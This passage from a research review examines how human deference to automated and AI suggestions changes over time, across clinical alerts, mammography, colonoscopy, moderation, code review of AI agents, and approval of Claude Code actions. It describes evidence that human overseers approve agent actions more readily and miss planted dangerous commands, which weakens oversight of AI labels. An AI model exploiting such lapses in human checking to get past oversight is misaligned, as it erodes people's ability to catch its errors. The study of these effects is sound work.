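The most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. An alert can therefore be correct even when overriding it is appropriate. A doctor who reads a warning, prescribes the drug anyway and orders extra blood tests has used the alert, even though the log records an override.

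*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* suggests that override rates can overstate how often clinicians reject correct alerts. In primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, clinicians overrode 60% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% appropriate. If that share held for every clinician and all the accepted alerts were correct, clinicians rejected about 32% of the correct alerts, roughly half the override rate. The inappropriate overrides were still serious, with more than a quarter putting patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure and about a fifth putting them at risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

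Even this estimate covers a single period. Measuring fatigue requires several estimates from the same clinicians, and researchers seldom collect them. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one review stated how to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

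Ray and colleagues recommend defining alert fatigue as a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This would distinguish fatigue from a low opinion of one kind of alert. In one study they discuss, drug-interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. Clinicians who were tired of alerts in general would probably override every type at a similar rate, so these clinicians may have underestimated how serious drug interactions are. If so, clearer information about severity might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

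### Alerts from predictive models

Newer alerts come from models that estimate a patient's risk. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. The model missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. It also performed much worse on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, so even its correct alerts may often have been for cases that staff already suspected. There is no earlier rate to compare with the 13%, so it could reflect growing fatigue or an opinion that staff formed in the first week.

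Some hospitals respond to alert fatigue by muting a patient's alerts for a period after one appears. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this with a later version of the Epic model. With muting, the area under the curve fell to 0.53, meaning the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often triggered premature alerts, and muting then hid alerts closer to the time when treatment mattered. In effect, muting discarded later warnings after a false one, much as a fatigued clinician might.

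Radiologists describe similar frustrations in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, where many respondents considered false positives a major practical barrier to using a tool that flags brain bleeds. When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms. If 2% of scans show a bleed, and a tool catches 95% of bleeds but wrongly flags 5% of the other scans, only 28% of its flags are right. A radiologist who takes each flag less seriously after a month may simply have learned that most flags are wrong.

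Override logs also don't record when a clinician assumes a prescription is safe because no alert appeared. Clinicians could override more warnings each year while also checking fewer of the prescriptions that trigger none. In image reading, software leaves most of the picture unmarked, and a reader who wrongly trusts an unmarked area can miss a cancer.

### Older software for reading mammograms

Radiologists began using computer-aided detection, software that marks possible cancers on mammograms, long before current AI systems. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) studied 43 US facilities from 1998 to 2002. At the seven that introduced the software, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. The share of cancers they found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that increase could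 be due to chance. Radiologists may have raised more false alarms because they followed some of the software's false marks.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with detection software and 130,000 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. But among radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with it. At those odds, a radiologist who finds 90% of cancers without the software would find about 83% with it.

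Radiologists would show such a loss if they looked less carefully at areas the software hadn't marked. But mammograms weren't randomly assigned to be read with or without the software, so differences in patients or facilities may have contributed. An average over several years also can't show whether the loss grew with use or existed from the first week.

### Agreement with chest X-ray software over three months

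Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing for drift in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. Four readers at each of two British hospital groups reviewed 180 chest X-rays with findings from commercial AI software, in ten sessions of 18 images over three months. Readers accepted the software's output if they agreed with every finding and otherwise rejected it. The software stayed the same throughout, and the researchers drew the images at random from past examinations, so no patient's care depended on the answers.

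At one site, acceptance began at about 72% and did not rise. At the other, the fitted trend rises from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. Luis and colleagues say the rise may reflect growing automation bias, but they caution that without correct answers for the images they cannot distinguish bias from justified trust.

Suppose the software was entirely right on 80% of the images, and readers began by accepting 85% of its right outputs and 15% of its wrong ones, or 71% of all outputs. Overall acceptance would rise to 83% if they started accepting all of the right outputs, or if they started accepting 75% of the wrong ones instead of 15%. Expert labels for the 180 X-rays would show which had happened.

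The rise itself is also uncertain. At the second site, one reader accepted more over time, another accepted less, and the other two showed no sustained trend. None of the four moved beyond the limits that Luis and colleagues had set for chance variation. The statistical model gave each reader a separate starting point but assumed they all followed the same trend, so it probably understates how much other readers might differ.

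Working conditions may explain the difference between the sites. Readers at the first site were mostly experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, while those at the second were senior trainee radiologists who fitted the reviews around clinical duties and on-call work. Because the two groups also differed in profession and experience, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fatigue. The system recorded when each reader reviewed each image, so matching those times to duty rosters could show whether acceptance rose late in a shift or after a night on call.

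Routine deployments produce more decisions, but the summaries of them are often less informative. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, 33 users of an AI system in Moscow gave feedback on 8,406 results and agreed with 79.2% of them. This is a single figure for the whole period, during which the developer also improved the model, so it cannot show whether users' deference changed over time.

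Many departments do not yet collect such data. Ten of the people interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not monitoring AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation. Comparing AI results with radiologists' reports was a common method among those who described one. If radiologists write their reports after seeing the AI's findings, growing deference would make the reports match those findings more often, and the software would appear to improve.

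### Learning an assistant's typical errors

Experienced users say they become more selective as they learn where a tool fails. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand who had each used AI for chest X-rays for four years. One with eight years in radiology said, "We've learned what it often gets wrong and check those again." Another said that radiologists know which findings the AI handles well or badly.

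These radiologists had far more experience than participants in most experiments. They averaged about 31 chest X-rays a day, or more than 28,000 over four years at 230 working days a year, although they may not have used AI on every one. They could also learn some correct answers from later scans, laboratory results and colleagues, while annotators rarely get such feedback.

Rechecking the kinds of cases an assistant is known to get wrong most often is better than trusting it less on every case. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors in 1,000 images, and 70 of them are among the 200 images that show one kind of finding. A radiologist who carefully rechecks only those 200 images could catch up to 70 of the errors. Rechecking 200 random images would cover only about 20.

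The interviews are weaker evidence that radiologists actually work this way. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong relied on conversations of 20 to 30 minutes and did not watch the radiologists read images or show them examples of AI output. The radiologists could describe only the errors they had noticed, so their list would leave out any subtle abnormality that the software regularly missed if they missed it too.

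Their accounts also leave open what they do when the AI flags nothing. One radiologist said that when the AI flags something she has not seen, she rechecks that spot. That habit catches false alarms but doesn't help her find abnormalities the AI misses. The mammography study described earlier found reduced attention to missed cancers, which radiologists might not notice in themselves.

Several participants worried more about other people than about themselves. A radiologist with 28 years' experience said that new graduates were more likely to trust AI output without question. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists fared worst when an AI system was wrong, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists also fell sharply. Long experience may reduce deference, but a radiologist's belief that it has done so doesn't show that it has.

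A behavioral test could plant errors both in the findings that radiologists call unreliable and in those they trust. If they have learned to check selectively, they should spend longer on the findings they distrust and catch more of the errors there. The test would also show whether they miss errors in the findings they trust, since the same learning might lead them to stop checking those.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of unaided skill

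A doctor performing a colonoscopy looks for polyps on live video, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the screen. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. This result does not show how doctors who have become used to the software perform without it.

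*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centers introduced it. After the introduction, the centers used AI on some examination dates but not others. Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% in 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction to 22.4% in 648 unassisted ones from the three months after it. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

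The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison centers that never introduced AI, so the researchers could not measure how detection would have changed without it. Patients may also have differed between the two periods in ways the analysis missed. The workload changed too, with the centers performing 1,382 colonoscopies in the later three months, including those with AI. Busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skill was intact. Sánchez considers the result a signal that needs further testing.

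The decline was also surprisingly fast. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study, and they averaged only about 39 with AI during those three months. They may still have been able to recognize adenomas but become less attentive when the software was off. If so, reminding them to search more carefully could restore their attention quickly, whereas regaining lost skill would require practice.

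The closest attempt at replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no decline in detection. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Detection meant finding at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, which does not require laboratory confirmation.

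| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors each performed about 180 colonoscopies with AI, several times the exposure in the Polish study, yet their detection rate barely changed. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss nearly as large as the Polish one remains possible, though the result makes it less likely.

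Counting all seven inexperienced doctors equally, their average detection rate was 31.8% before AI and 30.1% after it was withdrawn. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and patients and found no significant change. Pooling the colonoscopies misleadingly suggests that the doctors kept part of their improvement, because those who performed the most had higher detection rates, while three performed only 14 to 25 in the last phase. Trainees should also improve with practice, which could have offset a small harm from AI and kept the rate stable.

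*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, individual differences in ability could explain much of this. Even so, software that points out polyps may teach beginners to recognize them while giving experts less practice at searching.

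These colonoscopy studies compare doctors working without AI suggestions, so they measure unaided skill rather than deference. Lost skill could still lead to more undercorrection once AI is available again. Suppose the software marks 85% of polyps and a doctor finds 70% of the rest, so that together they find 95.5%. If the doctor's rate on unmarked polyps falls to 50%, the two together still find 92.5%. The total has fallen by only three points, but the doctor now misses half of the polyps that the software misses, up from 30%.

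In this example the doctor has not become more willing to trust the software. Comparing the doctor's assisted work with their current unassisted work would therefore show no deference, because both have become worse. Comparing the doctor with doctors who had never used AI would show the loss of skill. Lower skill could also increase deference by weakening self-confidence, as in Gao and Lee's model. Studies that measure only reliance would miss this decline in skill, and *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* finds this gap even in research on repeated use.

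### Better results in a large screening trial

Medical results can improve even when clinicians defer to AI. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026, and Sánchez summarizes them along with two earlier analyses.

| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
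|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings. AI support raised sensitivity without causing more false alarms and reduced the reading workload by 44%. The small difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The analyses did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

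The trial is strong evidence that radiologists working with AI can outperform standard practice under real conditions. It does not rule out growing deference, because the cancers that AI helps radiologists find could outnumber the extra ones they miss by trusting it. Sánchez's summary gives no trend by month or by radiologist.

The published totals allow a rough comparison of earlier and later participants. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Subtracting these women's results from the full trial's gives rates of roughly 7.3 and 4.7 for the other 26,000 or so. The advantage of AI support therefore showed no sign of shrinking during the trial. Its apparent growth could easily be chance, and these figures describe the screening program as a whole, not changes in individual radiologists.

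Interval cancers could provide a more direct measure. Researchers could re-examine the mammograms of women later diagnosed with one, count the visible cancers that the AI did not flag, and compare that number with the number of unflagged cancers that radiologists caught. If radiologists missed a growing share of unflagged cancers as they gained experience with the system, that would suggest drift. However, the AI-supported group had only about 82 interval cancers, and not all would have been visible at screening, so even this trial is probably too small to measure changes from year to year.

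## Moderators, code reviewers and other users over months

Content moderators and programmers review AI output all day, and their software logs each decision. These logs can cover far more people than the clinical studies, but, like annotation logs, they rarely record whether the AI was right.

### Content moderators and automated flags

A moderator decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules, often after software has flagged it. None of the moderation research described here tracks how often the same moderators agree with AI flags over time. Platforms' transparency reports usually give company-wide totals, such as posts removed and appeals upheld, which cannot show how any one moderator changes.

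Wikipedia's software highlights edits that a model scores as likely to be damaging. To measure how this flag influences moderators, TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker compared edits that scored just above the cutoff for a highlight with edits that scored just below it. Moderators undid the highlighted edits more often. Because the two sets are otherwise nearly alike, this difference comes mainly from the highlight.

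Researchers could detect drift by repeating the same comparison for the same moderators. Suppose a group undoes 12% of edits just below the cutoff and 20% of those just above it in its first month, then 12% and 26% in its sixth. The highlight's effect would have grown from 8 percentage points to 14. Some of that effect may be useful, since a highlight also draws attention to damage that moderators would have overlooked.

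Moderation decisions often have no single right answer, so it is hard to say when an AI's suggestion is wrong. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, cite evidence that moderators disagree at "modest, but concerning rates". Their tool uses past decisions to predict which cases moderators will disagree about, so that a panel can review them. They evaluated it with interviews, two datasets and a study in which moderators thought aloud while deciding real cases, but not over a long period. If two competent moderators would disagree about a post, one who upholds the AI's flag has not clearly made a mistake. A study of undercorrection would therefore need posts on which a panel largely agrees.

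The flags can also change without warning. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how OpenAI's and DeepSeek's systems moderated content during the summer of 2025 and found changes the companies had not announced. An update that adds many borderline flags would lower moderators' agreement with the flags even if they judged posts as before.

Some moderators decide in advance how far to rely on software. Reddit's AutoModerator lets them write rules that report or delete comments containing certain words, and *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) extends the idea by letting moderators specify when to trust an AI model. Moderators who come to defer more to tools like these could write broader rules, and that change would not show up in a log of individual decisions.

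*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) follows behavior over time in a system where contributors write notes and rate one another's. The system began to give more weight to agreement between contributors who usually disagree. Contributors and notes then gradually became less polarized, which suggests that an evaluation in the first weeks after a moderation tool changes could miss much of the users' response. The result does not measure deference, because the algorithm changed what contributors gained from agreeing with opponents and did not suggest a verdict on each note.

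### Seven months of reviewing AI-written code

The closest behavioral record of drift outside medicine comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AI agents there submit *pull requests*, or proposed changes to a project, and a human reviewer can approve a request, ask for changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least 10 times. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews, and sorted all the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time.

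| | Least experienced tenth | Most experienced tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The rise of 14.5 points is more than twice the rise from 30.1% to 36.8% between the early and late halves because it compares only the first and last tenths of an uneven increase. The two results agree, since the first five tenths average 29.3% and the last five average 36.7%.

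Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. These shares are a poor measure of how many people really drifted, because the median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews. For someone with that many reviews and a constant approval rate of one third, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 23 points from chance alone. The average across all 400 people, counting each reviewer equally, is much more reliable. It rose by 6.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.3.

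The rise was clearest for GitHub Copilot, whose 241 reviewers became 9.1 points more approving. Reviewers of Devin's code became 3.8 points more approving, which could be due to chance. The changes for the other two agents were smaller and even less certain.

Yu and colleagues tested several other explanations, including that the agents had improved during 2025, which would make approvals rise with the date. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted an equation that predicted approval from the date and the number of reviews the person had already done. More experience was associated with more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while a later date was for only 46%. This favors experience as the explanation, but date and experience rise together for any one person, and 17 reviews are too few to separate them well.

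An agent's code can also improve as its reviewers gain experience. A team that has used an agent for three months may write clearer instructions and give the agent tasks it handles well. Reviewers on that team would then approve more of the agent's code as they gained experience, regardless of the calendar date, without becoming more lenient.

The median number of lines changed per pull request stayed about the same, so the agents were not simply submitting smaller changes. But length is a weak guide to difficulty, since ten changed lines might correct spelling or introduce a subtle security flaw.

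Approval of the agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient toward all code. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds, too few had enough reviews in both periods to measure how individual reviewers changed.

Teams might also have moved easy work from people to agents. Suppose reviewers always approve 50% of easy changes and 20% of hard ones, whoever wrote them. If the easy share of the agents' work rises from a third to 70%, approval of their code rises from 30% to 41%. If the easy share of people's work falls from 60% to 30%, approval of their code falls from 38% to 29%. These invented numbers closely reproduce the real figures without any change in the reviewers' standards. The agents' changes stayed about the same length, which is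 some evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

### Whether code reviewers became habituated

Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits their results best. They rely mainly on the 22% fall in comments on specific lines of code, although rational learning could also lead reviewers to inspect code less.

Reviewers who approve more usually also write fewer comments, because a satisfied reviewer has less to point out. If approvals carried no comments on specific lines, the other reviews in the least experienced tenth would have averaged 1.40 comments each. The most experienced tenth had a smaller share of these other reviews, and at the same rate its overall average would be 0.81, close to the actual 0.79. Some approvals do carry comments, which weakens the effect, but requests for changes probably carry more comments than other reviews, and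 their share halved, which strengthens it.

The differences between reviewers are ambiguous in the same way. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose approval rate barely changed did not comment less. This would happen if reviewers became less attentive as they approved more, but also if the number of comments depended only on the verdict. Comparing early and late comments within each type of verdict would help separate these explanations.

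The evidence from waiting times is also inconclusive. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suggest that requests spent longer in a queue and that reviewers then spent less time inspecting them, but did not measure inspection time. A longer wait may also give automated tests and other reviewers time to find problems, leaving the last reviewer with better code.

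Approval rates are also hard to interpret when they are counted per review rather than per pull request. If a reviewer sends a pull request back twice before approving it, the log contains one approval in three reviews, but if the agent needs only one correction, it contains one in two. An agent that responds better to comments would therefore raise the approval rate even if reviewers held its code to the same standard.

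The results make it likely that approval of agents' code really rose, but without a measure of code quality they do not justify treating habituation as the leading explanation. Yu and colleagues' proposal to rotate reviewers makes most sense if habituation is the cause. A better test would measure the share of approved changes that later needed a bug fix or a reversal. That share should rise with reviewers' experience if they had become careless, but stay level or fall if the code had improved and they had kept their standards.

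### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of *turns* (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

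Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, with new users checking each step in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since people who no longer approve each action have to interrupt if they want to stop one. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate does not measure how many mistakes users missed, so these figures can't be used to judge whether experienced users supervise better or worse.

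The data also compare people at different levels of experience, who may have differed from the start. They cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. If a fifth of new users always approved everything automatically and were three times as likely as others to reach 750 sessions, they would make up 43% of the people who got that far. The rate of automatic approval would then appear to double, although nobody had changed.

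People can intervene less and hand over more work to an AI assistant without supervising it badly. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while their success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself judged which tasks were hardest and which succeeded. In another analysis, Anthropic found that people with more expertise in a subject got more work from Claude per instruction and succeeded more often.

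Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment that measured missed errors directly. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

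Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the dangerous command. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is stronger evidence of growing deference than any approval rate, because the planted command was known to be dangerous. However, it covers a single session, not months of use.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares people who saw it early with people who saw it late. If the researchers chose its position at random, the two groups should have been similar. If they inserted it after a set amount of time, the late group would contain more people who click through requests quickly. Anthropic does not say which method the study used or how many people were in each group. Anthropic also used the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so an independent replication would be useful.

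The cause of the decline is also uncertain. The testers may have tired, grown used to the requests, or concluded from a long run of harmless commands that the rest would be harmless too. A run of 50 harmless commands would not justify that conclusion by itself, because it gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of commands are dangerous, and 6% is a high rate if one mistake can destroy a project.

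In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the figure alone is weak evidence of deference. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Users no longer decide whether to allow each of those commands, so logs contain no approvals or rejections to count for them.

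### Growing agreement with chatbots

Some studies of chatbots also find that people go along with them more over time. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed misinformation with an AI. Their agreement with it rose from 20.9% at the start (23.0% in one of the paper's captions) to 28.5% in the fourth week. Most of the rise may have come early, since the difference between the second and fourth weeks could be due to chance.

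The participants also questioned the AI slightly more often, in 12.8% of cases at first, 17.7% in the second week and 15.6% in the fourth. Only the early increase was statistically significant. Like the interruptions in Claude Code, this suggests that people do not simply become passive. However, their independent reasoning did not seem to improve, so their growing agreement did not come from getting better at judging the claims alone.

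*Bowling with ChatGPT* covers a larger record, about 825,000 interactions that 300 people donated by using their European data rights. Conversations in which people followed a suggestion initiated by ChatGPT became four times as common. The increase was especially marked after the release of GPT-4o, so the assistant's behavior may explain much of it. For example, if ChatGPT went from making a suggestion in 10% of conversations to making one in 40%, and people always followed half of them, the share of conversations with a followed suggestion would rise from 5% to 20% with no change in deference.

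People may also rely more on a system as it becomes easier to predict. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), organizers used an AI agent to help with tasks such as assigning time slots and tracking progress. Their ratings of how much they relied on it rose from 4.90 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. They said they were more comfortable handing work over once they understood what the agent would do, but that they did not rely on it unconditionally. The ratings don't measure whether they noticed its mistakes.

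### Falling willingness to delegate

Familiarity does not always increase reliance. A study summarized in an abstract from the podcast network WRKdefined surveyed more than 1,000 Americans six times over ten months. They became less willing to delegate tasks to AI or share information with it, especially for personally meaningful activities, but their willingness to delegate professional writing stayed relatively stable.

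The details match a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute. IWM's *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction* has six waves and covers delegation and disclosure. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, which describes part of that research, reports 1,007 participants in the first wave, in late 2024, and 434 in the last, in mid-2025.

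If this is the same panel, 57% of the original participants were missing at the end. If half of the original group were willing to delegate a task, and 36% of them stayed compared with 50% of the unwilling, willingness would fall from 50% to 42% even though nobody had changed their mind. Ehrhardt planned to analyze changes within individuals, including whether finding their favorite AI more "creepy" than before predicted lower trust two months later.

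The WRKdefined abstract interprets the decline in willingness to delegate as calibration rather than simple habituation. But the decline does not show that people became better at judging AI, because they may have become too cautious. Willingness to delegate also differs from deference. Someone might ask an AI for help with fewer letters but accept its drafts with less checking.

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* reports that expert logistics planners in a 2025 field study by Kahr and colleagues came to trust an AI planning system more over time, even though they recognized its imperfections. Their trust also depended on the system's transparency and consistency and on their own values. Even as their trust grew, they may not have deferred more to the system's errors if, like the radiologists interviewed in Thailand, they had learned which outputs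 to recheck.

Kentucky judges provide a clearer case of declining influence. After the state introduced a risk score to guide pretrial release decisions, judges at first changed how they set bail, but Megan Stevenson found that they then returned toward their earlier habits. This shows that the score lost influence, but not whether the judges' decisions improved. If the recommendations they stopped following were right, they were overcorrecting.

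*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* also describes a study by Riedl and Bogert in which chess players who used AI feedback improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to engage with it. A single average may therefore hide differences in how people with the same tool and similar exposure develop.

### Why reliance rises in some settings and falls in others

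Part of the difference between usage logs and surveys may come from who remains in the data. Logs lose people who give up on a tool, while researchers can keep surveying them. Suppose 100 people each delegate half of their tasks to an assistant. Forty lose confidence and stop using it, and the other 60 increase their share to 55%. The tool's log would show average delegation rising from 50% to 55%, while a survey of all 100 people would show it falling to 33%.

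The type of work probably affects deference too. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans. Permission requests may appear dozens or hundreds of times a day, often in the middle of other work, and each concerns a small step. A plan determines the steps that follow, and asking for a different one is easy. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, so the gap may not be due to deference alone, but it suggests that the same people can review large decisions more strictly than small, frequent ones.

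The split in the American survey could be explained by how much a task depends on personal involvement. A routine business email mostly has to be clear and correct, so people have more reason to delegate it as AI improves. A letter to a grieving friend matters partly because the sender wrote it, so even perfect wording would not remove the objection to having an AI write it. More experience with an AI may also make its limits in such tasks more obvious.

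Established habits may also limit reliance. Kentucky's judges had decided whom to release before they were given scores, and they could still decide without them. Many people who use coding agents are forming their work habits while using the tool, and going back to writing everything by hand would slow them down. Habit could also help explain why planners who work with a consistent system every day come to trust it despite its flaws.

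Software may be a special case because programmers can run it to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that in fields where checking an AI's output takes as much expertise as producing it, people may be slower to stop approving each step, or may do so in a different way. They might instead accept the output because checking it is too hard. A moderator, for example, cannot run a test to see whether a post is satire.

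These explanations overlap, and the groups differ in their tools, tasks and measures. An experiment could separate some of the explanations by having the same people review both frequent small actions and occasional plans for several weeks, with errors planted at the same rate in each. If a random half could choose whether to use the assistant, and researchers kept testing those who stopped, the results would show how much of any rise in deference comes from people changing and how much from skeptics leaving.

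## What changing deference does to oversight labels

A wrong label can enter a dataset in two ways. The reviewer may keep a wrong suggestion, or may replace a right one with something wrong. For yes-or-no labels, where rejecting a wrong suggestion always produces the right answer, the two add up to:

label error rate = (1 − *p*) × *u* + *p* × *o*

As before, *p* is the assistant's accuracy, *u* is undercorrection and *o* is overcorrection. (With more than two possible labels, a reviewer can also reject a wrong suggestion and choose another wrong label, which adds to the total.)

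The reviewer in the earlier worked example had an assistant that was wrong on 10% of items. Over some months, undercorrection rose from 40% to 60% and overcorrection fell from 5% to 3%, while the acceptance rate rose by less than four points. Per 1,000 labels, the errors change as follows:

| | At the start | After drift |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions kept | 40 | 60 |
| Right suggestions changed | 45 | 27 |
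| Wrong labels in total | 85 | 87 |
| Share of wrong labels that repeat the assistant's mistakes | 47% | 69% |

The share of wrong labels barely changes, from 8.5% at the start to 8.7% later, so an audit that only counted them would miss the shift in the mix of errors. That mix matters once a project combines labels from several people or trains a model on them. Overcorrections often come from one person's lapse or misreading, so another reviewer will probably get the same item right. But when reviewers keep the assistant's mistakes, their errors fall on the same items, because the assistant shows everyone the same suggestion.

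### Voting and agreement between annotators

Many labeling projects give each item to three people and keep the majority's answer. If each of them independently keeps a wrong suggestion with probability *u*, then:

chance that the majority keeps it = *u*³ + 3*u*²(1 − *u*)

At 40% undercorrection, the majority keeps 35% of wrong suggestions, slightly fewer than one reviewer would. At 60% undercorrection, it keeps 65%, which is more than one reviewer would. Adding reviewers then raises the share further, to 68% for a majority of five.

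Voting still removes nearly all overcorrections, so the voted labels remain more accurate overall than a single reviewer's. But drift raises the error rate of the voted labels much more, from 4.2% to 6.7%, compared with a rise from 8.5% to 8.7% for a single reviewer. About 96% of the errors left after the vote repeat the assistant's.

Even these figures are optimistic, because some mistakes are hard for every reviewer to catch. In the emissions experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, workers missed 18% of miscopied numbers and 69% of rule errors. If an assistant made equal numbers of each, one reviewer would miss 43.5% of its mistakes and a majority vote of three would miss about 43%. The vote would catch more of the copying errors but miss more of the rule errors.

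Measuring agreement between annotators does not reveal this drift. Two reviewers with the starting rates in the worked example would agree on 86.7% of yes-or-no items. After drift they would agree on 90.0%, although slightly more of their labels would be wrong. High agreement shows that another annotator would probably give the same label. It is evidence that the label is accurate only if the annotators reached it independently, and they do not when they see the same AI suggestion.

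### Assistance on AI-safety tasks

The same pattern appears in tasks that resemble AI oversight. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, including whether a model was being deceptive, an agent's plan was unsafe or an answer was factually correct. The human label was the most common answer among three raters.

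The study tested two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in its high-confidence answers and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how often the human label was right without and with assistance. The middle row is calculated from the other published figures.

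| Questions | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Model right | about 76% → 84% | about 78% → 89% |
| Model wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

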